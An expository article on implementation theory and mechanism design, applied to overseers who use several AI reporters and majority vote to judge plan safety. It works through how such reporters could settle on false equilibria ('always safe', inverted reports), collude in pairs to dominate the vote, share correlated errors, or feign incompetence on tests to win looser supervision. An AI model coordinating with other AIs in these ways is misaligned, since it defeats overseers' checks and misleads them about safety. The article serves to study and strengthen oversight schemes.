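# Full and partial implementation: when several AI reporters can settle on a false consensus

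## Several reporters, one rule and more than one equilibrium

Implementation theory is a branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to bring about the result a designer wants, even when they know something the designer does not. It is part of mechanism design, which Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, likens to engineering because the designer starts from a goal and works back to an institution that would reach it. Partial implementation requires that at least one stable pattern of behaviour under the rules gives the right result, while full implementation requires that every stable pattern does.

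The distinction matters for AI safety because some safety plans have several AI systems check something that a human overseer cannot check alone. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists steering strategic AI agents towards desirable equilibria as an open problem, and notes that some proposals depend on independent models monitoring one another. An overseer would like to treat agreement among such models as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have made them agree.

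### Three reporters and a majority vote

Three AI reporters each examine a plan and say whether it is safe or unsafe, and the overseer accepts the majority's verdict. The *state* is whether the plan really is safe, and both possibilities are equally likely. Each reporter sees only a *private signal*, "safe" or "unsafe", which is correct with probability 0.8, and the reporters err independently.

The overseer cannot observe the state either, so it rewards agreement instead of accuracy. For each reporter, it picks one of the other two at random and gives that reporter a reward of 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they differ. Economists call this peer scoring, or peer prediction. The allowed reports, the majority rule and the rewards together form the *mechanism*.

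A *strategy* specifies what a reporter says after each signal it might receive. The reporter can pass the signal on, reverse it, or ignore it and always say the same thing. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each reporter, in which no reporter can raise its expected reward by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is called Bayesian because each reporter works out its expected reward using what it can infer from its own signal about the state and the other signals.

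Honest reporting passes this test. A reporter that has seen "safe" believes with probability 0.8 that the plan is safe, so the chance that another reporter also saw "safe" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the others are honest, an honest report earns 0.68 on average and a false one earns 0.32. The calculation is the same for a reporter that has seen "unsafe". If all three report honestly, the majority is right when all three signals are correct (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which happens 89.6% of the time. A single reporter is right 80% of the time. This improvement is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent and fairly reliable judges does better than one judge alone.

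Suppose that all three reporters say "safe" whatever they see. Their reports all match, so each earns 1. A reporter that switched to "unsafe" would match nobody and earn 0, so this is also an equilibrium. The reporters earn more in it than in the honest equilibrium, but the verdict is right only when the plan is safe, which is half the time.

Suppose, finally, that each reporter says the opposite of what it saw. A reporter that saw "safe" expects each of the others, with probability 0.68, to have seen "safe" too and so to say "unsafe". Its best reply is to say "unsafe" as well. The majority is now right only when at least two signals were wrong, which happens 10.4% of the time.

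| What all three do | Expected reward | Reward for the opposite report | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 0.68 | 0.32 | 89.6% |
| Always say "safe" | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Report the opposite of the signal | 0.68 | 0.32 | 10.4% |

There are others. "Always unsafe" mirrors "always safe", and if all three toss fair coins, no reporter can do better than toss one too.

An overseer that judged many plans would notice reporters that never said "unsafe". Inverted reporting is harder to spot because all three reports agree 52% of the time under both honesty and inversion, and "safe" and "unsafe" come up equally often in both cases. The overseer can't use any statistic to distinguish the two unless it knows the true state of some plans.

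The example's multiple equilibria do not depend on its particular numbers. Yan (2025), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, describes a company board that relies on two analysts with positively correlated signals about demand and pays them if and only if their reports agree. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so are always saying "high" and saying "high" on a low signal and "low" on a high one.

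### Some equilibrium, or every equilibrium

To judge which of these equilibria are acceptable, the overseer needs a *target rule*, which specifies the verdict it wants in each situation. It cannot reasonably demand the true state, since three noisy signals do not always reveal it. It can ask at most for the verdict that most of the signals support, because no other use of the signals is right more often when the states are equally likely and the reporters equally good. Honest reporting always produces that verdict, and inverted reporting never does.

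Yan's definitions then carry over directly. A mechanism partially implements the target rule if at least one of its equilibria produces the target verdict for every combination of signals. It fully implements the rule if, in addition, no equilibrium produces anything else. The three-reporter mechanism meets the partial standard and fails the full one. (Usage varies: the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, uses "weak" implementation for the requirement that every equilibrium be optimal.)

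A claim that the scheme is safe needs either full implementation or a separate argument about which equilibrium the reporters will reach. Showing that honesty is an equilibrium establishes that the verdict *can* be right 89.6% of the time. The same mechanism with the same reporters is equally consistent with 10.4%, the worst accuracy that any use of the three signals could produce. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about elections. When "bad equilibria" exist alongside good ones, nobody can predict what strategic voters will do, and calling one equilibrium natural does not mean they will play it. Full implementation makes that prediction unnecessary. *Price & Choose* (2022), for example, constructs a mechanism that secures a desirable outcome "regardless of equilibrium selection". The revelation principle, the theorem that lets designers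 restrict their search to mechanisms that simply ask for private information, does not eliminate the extra equilibria.

*Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) argues that counting every Nash equilibrium is too strict, because some are intuitively implausible and a designer who guards against all of them will give up achievable goals. This objection is fair for some equilibria, perhaps including the inverted one, in which three reporters must arrive at the same odd relabelling for no extra reward. It is much weaker for "always safe", which is simpler than honesty and earns almost 50% more reward.

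Multiple equilibria are not rare in practice either. The Swedish Academy's survey cites the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the bid exceeds the asking price. It has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the most efficient trade that private information permits to no gain at all.

Full implementation is sometimes possible even so, and Maskin's lecture gives a small example. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, but only Alice and Bob know the state. Asking them does not work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both. Alice therefore always announces state 2, and Bob always announces state 1. The authority can then only toss a coin, so it chooses the right fuel half the time.

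Maskin's alternative has Alice choose a row and Bob a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob ranks nuclear first, then oil, coal and gas, so he does better with Left whichever row Alice picks. Alice prefers oil to nuclear in this state, so she picks Top. In state 2, Alice ranks nuclear first, then gas, coal and oil, so she does better with Bottom whichever column Bob picks. Bob prefers gas to nuclear in this state, so he picks Right. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it yields the fuel the authority wanted. But Alice and Bob know the state for certain and care which fuel they get, whereas the three reporters have only noisy signals and care only about matching.

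### Three causes of a false consensus

Different causes can lead reporters to agree on an answer that does not follow the evidence, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

The reporters may be stuck in an equilibrium that none of them gains by leaving on its own, even if they never agreed on anything. If each reporter expects the others to say "safe", saying "safe" is the best it can do, so they all say it and the expectation comes true. Economists sometimes call such outcomes collusive anyway. The Swedish Academy's survey describes auctions of divisible goods in which each bidder bids aggressively for anything less than its expected share. This deters the others from trying to win more, so the seller gets a very low price even without a secret pact among the bidders.

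Collusion proper means that several reporters deviate together. Equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because its definition considers only one deviator at a time. Suppose two of the three reporters in the honest equilibrium agree to always say "safe". Each matches its partner every time and the honest third reporter half the time, so each earns 0.75 instead of 0.68. The pact needs no enforcement, because a member that went back to honesty alone would earn 0.59. Since the two form a majority, the verdict is now "safe" for every plan. The third reporter earns only 0.5 by staying honest and would earn 1 by joining them.

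Such pacts may be easier for AI systems to make than for people. UK AISI points out that an AI might make its commitments credible by sharing some of its code or written reasoning with another AI, and that AIs might coordinate without communicating, in ways people would find hard to detect.

The remaining cause is shared error, which involves no strategy. Reporters that are near-copies of one another may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all three receive the same signal. They report it honestly, agree every time, earn the full reward of 1, and are right 80% of the time. An overseer who believed their errors were independent would treat a unanimous verdict as 98.5% reliable (0.512 out of 0.52). Changing the rewards won't fix this, because the reporters are already telling everything they know. UK AISI lists as an open question what "independent" has to mean for such schemes to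 work.

### When every reporter wants the right verdict

The same problem can arise without payments for agreement. Suppose each reporter cares only about whether the verdict is correct, with a utility of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

"Always safe" is still an equilibrium, because no reporter can gain by deviating alone. When the other two say "safe", they already form a majority, so a reporter that says "unsafe" doesn't change the outcome, however good its evidence. More generally, when three or more people vote between two options at no cost, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to vote for the same option, whatever they prefer (Osborne 2025, *Models in Political Economy*).

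The inverted equilibrium disappears if the reporters want the verdict to be right. When two reporters invert their signals, the third can raise the verdict's accuracy from 10.4% to 29.6% by reporting honestly, so it will switch. Such reporters can also improve the verdict by changing strategy together. If two of them leave "always safe" and report honestly, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. Han and colleagues prove a similar result for large electorates, including ones where some voters favour one side regardless of the facts, as long as no such faction can decide the vote by itself. If no group of voters can gain appreciably by changing strategy together, the vote almost certainly goes the way an informed majority would want. The theorem assumes, though, that groups coordinate whenever they would gain by it.

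Another fix is to tighten the definition of equilibrium. One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. For well-meaning reporters in the three-reporter example, honesty weakly dominates "always safe". A report matters only when the other two split, and a reporter can learn at most as much from a split as from one extra signal, which may balance its own but cannot outweigh it. Honesty therefore does no harm if the others always report "safe", and it helps if they don't. Ruling out weakly dominated strategies leaves only honest reporting.

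The repair depends on the symmetry of the example. Han and colleagues consider voters who see a "high" signal with probability 0.9 when a risk is high and 0.4 when it is low. Suppose there are three such voters, both states are equally likely, and one voter sees "high". If the other two vote honestly, this voter's choice matters only when they split, which happens with probability 0.48 when the risk is low and 0.18 when it is high. A split therefore outweighs the voter's own signal, and the voter should conclude that the risk is probably low. Honest voting is then not an equilibrium, even though all three voters want the same thing.

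Osborne also shows a bad equilibrium that survives the tighter definition. Suppose one voter knows which of two options is right, while four know nothing beyond a prior that favours the first option. All five want the right result, and any of them may abstain. If the four abstained, the informed voter would get it right every time. But if all four vote for the first option, it always wins, and no voter can change that alone. Voting for the first option is not weakly dominated for the four, because it would be their best choice if everyone else abstained. Osborne excludes dominated strategies in several models but is wary of doing so, because the equilibria this discards may behave differently from those it keeps.

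When reporters are rewarded for agreement, the tighter definition does not help even in the symmetric case. If the others keep to "always safe", a well-meaning reporter loses nothing by abandoning it, so a small doubt about them is enough to make it switch, but a reporter rewarded for matching would lose its entire reward. "Always safe" is then the strict best reply to itself, so no strategy weakly dominates it, and excluding dominated strategies removes none of the three equilibria in the table.

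## What the revelation principle guarantees and what it leaves open

The majority vote with peer scoring is a *direct mechanism*, because the overseer asks each reporter for its private information and nothing else. A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is one of its equilibria, as it is in the three-reporter example. Much of mechanism design considers only incentive-compatible direct mechanisms because of the revelation principle. By this theorem, a designer can achieve in the honest equilibrium of a direct mechanism whatever it can achieve in any equilibrium of any mechanism.

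Allan Gibbard proved a version of the revelation principle in 1973 for *dominant strategies*, which do at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other participants do. Several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it to Bayesian Nash equilibrium around 1979. Myerson's 1982 version also covers participants whose actions the designer cannot see.

### How honesty copies an equilibrium

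For example, two bidders in an auction submit sealed bids for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows its own value for the painting and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium each bids half its value. A bidder with a value of 80 bids 40, wins with probability 0.8 and makes an expected profit of 32.

Now suppose the auctioneer asks the bidders for their values and runs the same auction, entering half of each stated value as the bid. If the other bidder is honest, our bidder can state 80 and have a bid of 40, as before. If it states 60, the auctioneer enters 30, and the expected profit falls to 30. The bidder could have bid 30 under the old rules and had no reason to, so it has no reason to state 60 now.

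The general proof has the same structure. Take any mechanism and any one of its equilibria. Let *t*ᵢ be what reporter *i* privately knows, σᵢ(*t*ᵢ) the message it sends in that equilibrium, and *g* the rule that turns messages into a verdict and rewards. The designer builds a new rule *h* that asks for the private information and sends the old messages on the reporters' behalf:

*h*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *g*(σ₁(*t*₁), …, σₙ(*t*ₙ))

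If everyone is honest, the verdict and the rewards are the same as in the old equilibrium. If reporter *i* falsely claims *t*ᵢ′ while the others are honest, the designer sends σᵢ(*t*ᵢ′) on its behalf. Reporter *i* could have sent that message under the old rules while the others followed their old strategies, and it would not have gained, because those strategies were an equilibrium. So it does not gain by lying now, and honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism.

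This argument works for bad equilibria as well as good ones. If the designer applies the recipe to the inverted equilibrium of the three-reporter example, the resulting mechanism reverses each report before counting the votes. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this mechanism, so the mechanism is incentive compatible, but its verdict under honest reporting is right only 10.4% of the time.

### Equilibria that the copy does not control

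The proof compares honesty with lying only for a reporter whose colleagues are all honest, so it cannot rule out an equilibrium in which every reporter lies. The recipe can even introduce bad equilibria, because it discards every message that nobody sent in the equilibrium being copied, and some of those messages may have prevented bad equilibria in the original mechanism.

Consider again three reporters that care only about getting the verdict right. Let each attach a whole number to its report. If all the numbers are 0, the majority decides. Otherwise the reporter with the highest number decides alone, and a fixed order breaks ties. It is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and attach 0, since a reporter that attached 1 would replace a verdict that is right 89.6% of the time with its own signal, which is right 80% of the time. "Always safe" with 0 attached is no longer an equilibrium,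 because any reporter could attach 1, report its signal and raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. In fact no equilibrium of this mechanism can be right less than 80% of the time, since a reporter could always outbid the others and follow its own signal. (Some equilibria do stop at 80%, with one reporter deciding alone, so this is still short of full implementation.)

In the honest equilibrium, every reporter attaches 0. Applying the revelation principle to this equilibrium produces a mechanism in which the designer attaches 0 for everyone, which is a plain majority vote. "Always safe" is then an equilibrium again, because the option to attach a nonzero number had removed it, even though honest reporters never used that option.

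Repullo (1985), in *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information*, found a related problem in mechanisms built on dominant strategies. There are two agents, here called A and B, and each is privately either a "low" or a "high" type. The designer wants outcome *a* if both are low, *b* if only B is high, *c* if only A is high, and *d* if both are high. When both are in fact low, the direct mechanism gives them these payoffs, with A's first:

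| | B reports low | B reports high |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports low** | *a*: 2, 2 | *b*: 4, 2 |
| **A reports high** | *c*: 2, 4 | *d*: 4, 4 |

Neither A nor B can change its own payoff by changing its report, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both, but so is lying. If both lie, each gets 4 instead of 2 and the designer gets *d* instead of *a*.

The direct mechanism came from an indirect one in which each agent had a third message that neither type would ever choose. If B sent its third message, a low-type A would earn 4 by sending the low type's message and 2 by sending the high type's. This was the only case in which A earned less by imitating the high type. The direct mechanism drops the third message, so lying is as good as honesty in every remaining case.

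Repullo then proved that if the original mechanism works in dominant strategies, every Nash or Bayesian equilibrium outcome of its direct version is also an equilibrium outcome of the original. In the example, two low types who both sent the high type's message in the original mechanism would also have reached *d*, and neither could have gained by changing only their own message. The original looked safe only because the designer assumed that agents would play their dominant strategies and did not examine the other equilibria. Repullo concluded that, without a theory of how agents select an equilibrium, a designer should require every Nash or Bayesian equilibrium to give an acceptable outcome.

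The second-price auction has bad equilibria of the same kind. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose the object is worth 100 to Ann and 60 to Ben. If both bid their true values, Ann wins and pays 60. But suppose Ben bids 150 and Ann bids 0. Ben wins and pays nothing, so he can't do better, and Ann could win only by paying 150 for something worth 100 to her. Neither gains by changing their bid alone, so these bids are an equilibrium, even though the object goes to the person who values it less and the seller receives nothing.

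Economists disagree about how much this matters. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, treats second-price auctions as free of tacit collusion because they give bidders a dominant strategy. That is reasonable for a single auction between strangers. Ann's bid of 0 is never better than a bid of 100 and is worse if Ben might bid less than she expects, so a little doubt about Ben should make her bid honestly. The same doubt gives Repullo's low types no reason to be honest, because their lie is never worse than the truth and both are better off if both lie.

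### Agents who prefer the dishonest equilibrium

Repullo's agents gain from lying together, and so do agents in more practical settings. *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* (Demski and Sappington, 1984) studies a principal, such as a firm's owner, who contracts with two agents. Each agent knows its own productivity and has partial information about the other's. Because the two productivities are related, the principal can use one agent's results to judge the other's claims. An agent that falsely claims low productivity looks suspicious if the other does well. But if both claim low productivity, each makes the other's claim more believable.

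The contract that is best for the principal when both agents are honest also has another equilibrium, in which both agents are better off and the principal is strictly worse off. Demski and Sappington's remedy was to make honesty dominant for one agent and a best reply to honesty for the other. The second agent can then work out that its partner will be honest, so it has no reason to lie itself. This remedy costs the principal more, because the principal must pay an agent more to be honest whatever its partner does than to be honest only if its partner is.

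The extra requirement can change the shape of the contract as well as its cost. Glover considers two agents who can work or shirk, with an audit that gives separate evidence about each one's effort. If the principal only needs "both work" to be an equilibrium, each agent's pay need depend only on the audit of its own effort. If the principal must also eliminate "both shirk" by making work dominant, each agent should earn most when the audit suggests that it worked and its partner shirked, because that is when the agents may be sliding into the bad equilibrium. A designer who first optimised for the honest equilibrium would have discarded the evidence about the partner's effort as uninformative.

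The economists Susan Athey and Ilya Segal developed the *team mechanism* for decisions that recur over time. It pays each agent the benefit that the others report from each decision. If the others are honest, an agent's total payoff is the whole group's benefit, so the agent wants the decision that is best for the group and reports honestly to get it. Csóka (2021), *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, gives a numerical example with two agents. In every round, each agent privately learns whether a project is worth 1000 or −1 to it, with equal probability. The designer approves the project if the reported values add up to more than zero, so if both agents report honestly, it rejects only projects worth −1 to both.

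An agent whose true value is −1 loses nothing by reporting 1000 if it expects the other to report 1000, because the project will go ahead in any case. But the false report raises the other agent's payment by 1001. If both agents report 1000 in every round, neither can gain by stopping alone. Each earns 1499.5 a round on average, compared with 999.5 if both are honest, and the designer's average total payments rise from 999.5 to 2000. Repetition strengthens the arrangement, because each agent can keep reporting 1000 only as long as the other does. An agent that honestly reports −1 then gains nothing in that round and loses the benefit of the other's false reports in later rounds.

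The damage to the decisions is small here, since an unwanted project loses only 2. It is larger in another of Csóka's examples, which uses a version of the mechanism in which the agents pay one another. Two agents, Blue and Red, each gain 4 from a project if their private stake in it turns out to be high and 1 if it turns out to be low. A third, Green, loses 6, so the project is worthwhile only if both stakes are high. Over two rounds, Blue and Red report the probability that their own stake will be high. An agent that raises its estimate must pay for the expected harm to the others, and the price depends on the other agent's previous report. If Blue and Red both report 0 in the first round, each can raise its estimate to 1 in the second for free. Both do this, so the project always goes ahead. Each earns 2.75 on average instead of the 1 they would earn by reporting honestly, while the three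 agents' combined gain from the project falls from 0.5 to −1.

Honesty is still an equilibrium in this example, but it is weakly dominated, because an agent never loses, and may gain, by raising its final estimate to 1 when the price is zero. Excluding dominated strategies, which removed "always safe" for well-meaning reporters, would therefore remove honesty in this example.

Csóka repairs the mechanism by taking reports one at a time and charging each agent for the effect of its report, given the reports already received. By reporting honestly, each agent can then guarantee itself a certain expected payoff whatever the others do, and these guaranteed payoffs add up to the largest total the group could earn. Since no agent will accept less than it can guarantee itself, every equilibrium must reach that total, and no coalition can gain by lying together. This result is far stronger than incentive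 compatibility. But it requires that the agents have a stake in the decision, unlike reporters paid to match, and that the designer wants to serve their combined interest.

### Adding messages back

If discarding messages can allow bad equilibria, a designer can try to remove them by adding messages. *Stopping agents from "cheating"* (1988) does this for Demski and Sappington's problem by offering one agent a range of extra output levels, and the agent's choice shows the principal how far the other agent is cheating. The payments make the honest equilibrium the only one. Unlike Demski and Sappington's remedy, they cost the principal nothing extra, because the agent never uses the added options in equilibrium.

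Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990), in *Implementation via Augmented Revelation Mechanisms*, turned this into a general procedure. The designer starts with an incentive-compatible direct mechanism and adds messages that break the unwanted equilibria while leaving the honest one intact. They proved that if any mechanism fully implements a target rule, some mechanism of this form does too. Full implementation therefore has its own revelation principle, but designers must search over honest reports plus an unspecified set of further messages, and the theorem does not guarantee that a suitable set exists. Maskin's theorem, the subject of the next section, is the best-known result on when one does.

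Glover objects on practical grounds that these mechanisms tend to be complicated, and that many need infinitely many messages even when each agent has only two possible types. The whole numbers in the example above are a mild instance. When two agents both want the last word, each wants to name a higher number than the other, so the designer removes an equilibrium by leaving both agents without a best choice. In 1992 the economist Matthew Jackson questioned whether people can learn much about workable institutions from such constructions. Glover's own alternatives use fewer messages and rely only on agents avoiding strategies that are strictly worse than another, and expecting one another to do so, but they reach the principal's preferred outcome only approximately.

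### The principle applied to AI agents

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend the revelation principle to AI systems in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They describe an AI agent by what it wants, what it can do and what it knows, all of which may be hidden from the designer. In their framework, a "report" can be any behaviour before deployment that the designer bases later decisions on, such as a score on a capability test. An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. After the reports, the designer privately recommends a plan of action to each agent, and the agents act.

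Incentive compatibility is therefore more demanding here than in a vote. An agent must have no reason to misreport, to disobey its recommendation, or to do both, for example by feigning incompetence to win looser supervision and then doing something dangerous. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can still restrict attention to direct mechanisms with honest and obedient agents, however many agents there are. They use the standard argument, in which the designer works out what each agent would have done in the equilibrium of the original mechanism and recommends that action. The designer draws the recommendations jointly to preserve any correlation between the agents' original instructions.

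They focus largely on partial implementation and leave full implementation to future work, noting that it could deter collusion among agents. When they show that peer scoring can discipline AI agents, for instance, they show only that honesty and obedience are *an* equilibrium under suitable rewards. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends their framework to agents that act over many periods, where a report today can affect an agent's permissions tomorrow. The central theorem again replaces an arbitrary mechanism with a direct one in which honesty and obedience are jointly incentive compatible, so it too establishes one equilibrium without ruling out others.

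Theorists have good reason to work this way, because partial implementation is much easier to analyse. In the three-reporter example, a designer can confirm that honesty is an equilibrium with two comparisons per reporter, one for each signal. To find every equilibrium, the designer would have to examine 64 combinations of pure strategies (four strategies for each of three reporters) and then all the ways the reporters could randomise between their strategies. For a single AI agent, Bergemann and colleagues show that a computer can check efficiently whether rewards exist that support a given policy. Partial and full implementation then differ only in how the agent breaks ties, because it has no other agents to coordinate with. With several agents, the difference can be as large as it was in the majority vote.

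The revelation principle also implies that if no direct mechanism achieves a goal in its honest equilibrium, no mechanism achieves it in any equilibrium, which rules out full implementation too. An overseer can therefore rely on negative results about partial implementation, and can stop looking for a mechanism once a goal is shown to be unattainable. Only positive results need a further argument before they count as evidence of safety.

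Finally, the designer of a direct mechanism can tell everyone which equilibrium is intended. Honesty is simple to describe, and an instruction to be honest may be enough to make each agent expect it of the others. This is the strongest defence of partial implementation, and it is plausible when the agents do about as well under honesty as under anything else. It is much less plausible for Demski and Sappington's agents, who both prefer the other equilibrium to the honest one and know this about each other.

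A recommendation can also fail when the agents have even slight doubts about one another. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2022) describes two investigators who can each learn, at a cost, whether a defendant is guilty. Each earns a fixed reward if their reports match. If the reports differ, the defendant is convicted with probability one half. If the reward is large enough, it is an equilibrium for both to investigate and report what they find.

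Pei and Strulovici's example then adds a tiny probability that investigator 1 wants an acquittal so much that it will say "innocent" regardless. Investigator 2 sometimes receives information that makes this bias slightly more likely than not, and then does best to say "innocent" as well, without investigating. An unbiased investigator 1 that thinks investigator 2 is probably in this position will do the same. So will an investigator 2 that thinks investigator 1 probably suspects this, and so on. In the only equilibrium left, nobody investigates and both always say "innocent", however small the original probability of bias. Pei and Strulovici show that acquitting unless both say "guilty", and paying more for agreement on guilt than for agreement on innocence, can restore an approximately honest equilibrium. Their example shows that an instruction to be honest works only to the extent that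 agents trust each other to follow it.

### Incentive compatibility as assurance when the rule is fixed

The designer in the proof of the revelation principle knows which equilibrium it is copying and builds the rule *h* around it. The rule is in effect a decoder for one way of encoding private information in reports. An overseer that commits to majority vote has chosen the decoder that suits honest reporters, and it will use that decoder whether or not the reports are honest.

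In the inverted equilibrium, the reports contain exactly as much information as honest ones. If the overseer knew that the reporters were inverting, it could adopt the minority's answer and be right 89.6% of the time. Its accuracy is 10.4% only because it applies the rule meant for honest reports. In the "always safe" equilibrium, the reports contain no information, so no rule could do better than chance, but a fixed rule still turns them into a unanimous verdict that looks like strong evidence.

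Incentive compatibility therefore guarantees only that, if each reporter expects the others to be honest and the designer is right about their rewards and signals, no reporter gains by being the only dishonest one. Someone defending an oversight scheme on this basis still needs either full implementation or a reason to think the reporters will expect honesty from each other. They also need an answer to collusion.

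The size of the gap depends on how confident the overseer can be that the reporters are in the honest equilibrium. The three-reporter scheme approves 10.4% of unsafe plans under honest reporting and all of them under "always safe". If the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the reporters have settled on "always safe", the probability that an unsafe plan gets through rises to 14.9%. Adding reporters can lower this probability, but not below 5%. With eleven honest reporters, each right 80% of the time, the majority would approve only 1.2% of unsafe plans, but the same 5% chance of "always safe" raises the overall figure to 6.1%.

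## When every equilibrium can be made to give the right answer

Whether any mechanism can fully implement a target rule depends on how the reporters' preferences change with the state. Economists first answered this question for *complete information*, where every reporter knows the state, knows that the others know it, and so on, but the overseer doesn't know the state.

### Maskin monotonicity

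An outcome here includes everything the mechanism decides, so both the verdict and the rewards. A target rule is *Maskin monotonic* if an outcome that is right in one state stays right in any other state where it has not fallen, in any agent's ranking, relative to any alternative. Put the other way round, if outcome *a* is right in state θ but wrong in state θ′, there must be some agent *i* and some alternative *b* for which

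*u*ᵢ(*a*, θ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ) and *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ′) > *u*ᵢ(*a*, θ′).

The energy authority's target in Maskin's example is monotonic because oil is right only in state 1, and Alice prefers oil to nuclear in state 1 but nuclear to oil in state 2. The mechanism uses this reversal. When the outcome is oil, Alice can change it to nuclear by switching rows, and she wants to do so only in state 2.

*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) gives a short proof that full implementation in Nash equilibrium requires monotonicity. Suppose a mechanism fully implements the target rule, and some equilibrium in state θ produces *a*. Then no agent can get an outcome it prefers to *a* by changing only its own message. Now let the state change to θ′ without *a* falling in anyone's ranking. Each agent can still reach only the same outcomes and still prefers none of them to *a*, so the same messages form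 an equilibrium in θ′. Every equilibrium outcome in θ′ is right by assumption, so *a* is right in θ′ too.

Reporters that care only about their reward rank outcomes the same way whether the plan is safe or unsafe, so no outcome ever falls in anyone's ranking. If they all know the state, any messages that are in equilibrium for a safe plan are also in equilibrium for an unsafe one. The overseer can therefore fully implement only a constant verdict, such as "approve everything", whatever mechanism it uses. Replacing Nash equilibrium with a stricter concept does not help, because every refinement still requires some agent's preferences to differ between the two states, as Maskin and Sjostrom note.

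Partial implementation is trivial in the same setting. With three reporters, the overseer can ask each one for the state and ignore a single dissenter. A reporter then can't change the verdict when the other two agree, so it is an equilibrium for all three to report honestly, and also for all three to tell the same lie.

A tiny preference for correct verdicts is enough to satisfy monotonicity. Suppose one reporter values a correct verdict at a thousandth of its usual reward. With rewards held fixed, it then prefers the verdict "safe" when the plan is safe and "unsafe" when the plan is unsafe. A mechanism can use this difference in preferences.

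### Unanimity, a lone dissenter and everything else

Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which Maskin first circulated in 1977, shows that with three or more agents, any monotonic target rule that also satisfies *no veto power* can be fully implemented. A rule satisfies no veto power if it counts an outcome as right whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first.

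Maskin's proof constructs a mechanism. Each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number, and three rules turn these announcements into a result:

1. If all agents announce the same state θ and the same outcome *a*, and *a* is right in θ, the result is *a*.
2. If all but one agree in this way, the dissenter can have the outcome it proposes, but only if it would like that outcome no better than *a* in state θ. Otherwise the result is *a*.
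3. In every other case, the agent with the highest number chooses the outcome, and a fixed order breaks ties.

Suppose three reporters all know the state and want a correct verdict. The plan is unsafe, but all three announce that it is safe. Under majority vote, this false consensus is an equilibrium. Rule 2 lets a single dissenter change the verdict to "unsafe", because a reporter that wants a correct verdict would not want that change if the plan were safe, as the other two claim. The dissenter gains by objecting, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium under rule 2. If the plan is safe, a dissenter could still force the verdict "unsafe", but it would not want to.

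The same reasoning works for any monotonic target. If everyone agrees on a false state and the result is wrong, monotonicity guarantees that some agent prefers some alternative to that result in the true state but not in the announced one. Rule 2 lets that agent get the alternative by dissenting. If everyone agrees on the true state, a dissenter can only change the result to something it doesn't prefer.

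That leaves the cases where the agents disagree. Every agent, except possibly one, could trigger rule 3, name the highest number and take its favourite outcome. These agents will refrain only if they already have their favourite, and then the no-veto-power condition makes the outcome right. When outcomes include money that each agent wants to keep for itself, no two agents have the same favourite, so these cases contain no equilibrium.

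The mechanism needs three agents because, with only two, nobody could tell which one was dissenting. It also needs an overseer that will keep its word. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that the overseer learns something about the state from a dissenter's objection, and may then prefer a different outcome from the one it promised. If the agents expect the overseer to change the rules, they may lose their incentive to object.

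The strictness of monotonicity depends on which preferences the designer must allow for. If voters may rank three or more options in any strict order, and each option is right for some set of rankings, the only monotonic rules that always pick a single winner are dictatorships. Monotonicity is much easier to satisfy when there are only two reporting options and the reporters' motives are known.

### Deceptions and whistle-blowers

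In the original example, each of the three reporters has only its own signal, and the overseer can use this even if the reporters care only about reward. A reporter that saw "safe" thinks there is a 0.68 chance that a given colleague also saw "safe", while one that saw "unsafe" thinks the chance is 0.32, so they would accept different bets on what the colleague will say.

A *deception* α specifies, for each signal a reporter might receive, which signal it pretends to have received. "Always safe" and inversion are both deceptions. Let *t*ᵢ be reporter *i*'s signal, *t*₋ᵢ the signals of the others, and *f* the target rule, including the rewards. *Bayesian monotonicity* requires that for every deception that changes the outcome, there is a potential whistle-blower *i* and an alternative rule *y*, based on the others' reports, such that

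E[*u*ᵢ(*f*(*t*)) | *t*ᵢ] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*y*(*t*₋ᵢ)) | *t*ᵢ] for every signal *t*ᵢ, and

E[*u*ᵢ(*y*(α₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ))) | *t*ᵢ′] > E[*u*ᵢ(*f*(α(*t*))) | *t*ᵢ′] for at least one signal *t*ᵢ′.

The first condition means that the whistle-blower never gains from a false alarm when everyone is honest, and the second means that it gains from raising the alarm when the deception is real.

A side bet can serve this purpose against "always safe". A reporter may pay 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if a named colleague says "safe". If the colleague is honest, the ticket is worth at most 0.68, so a buyer loses at least 0.07 on average. If everyone always says "safe", the ticket always pays, and the buyer gains 0.25 each time.

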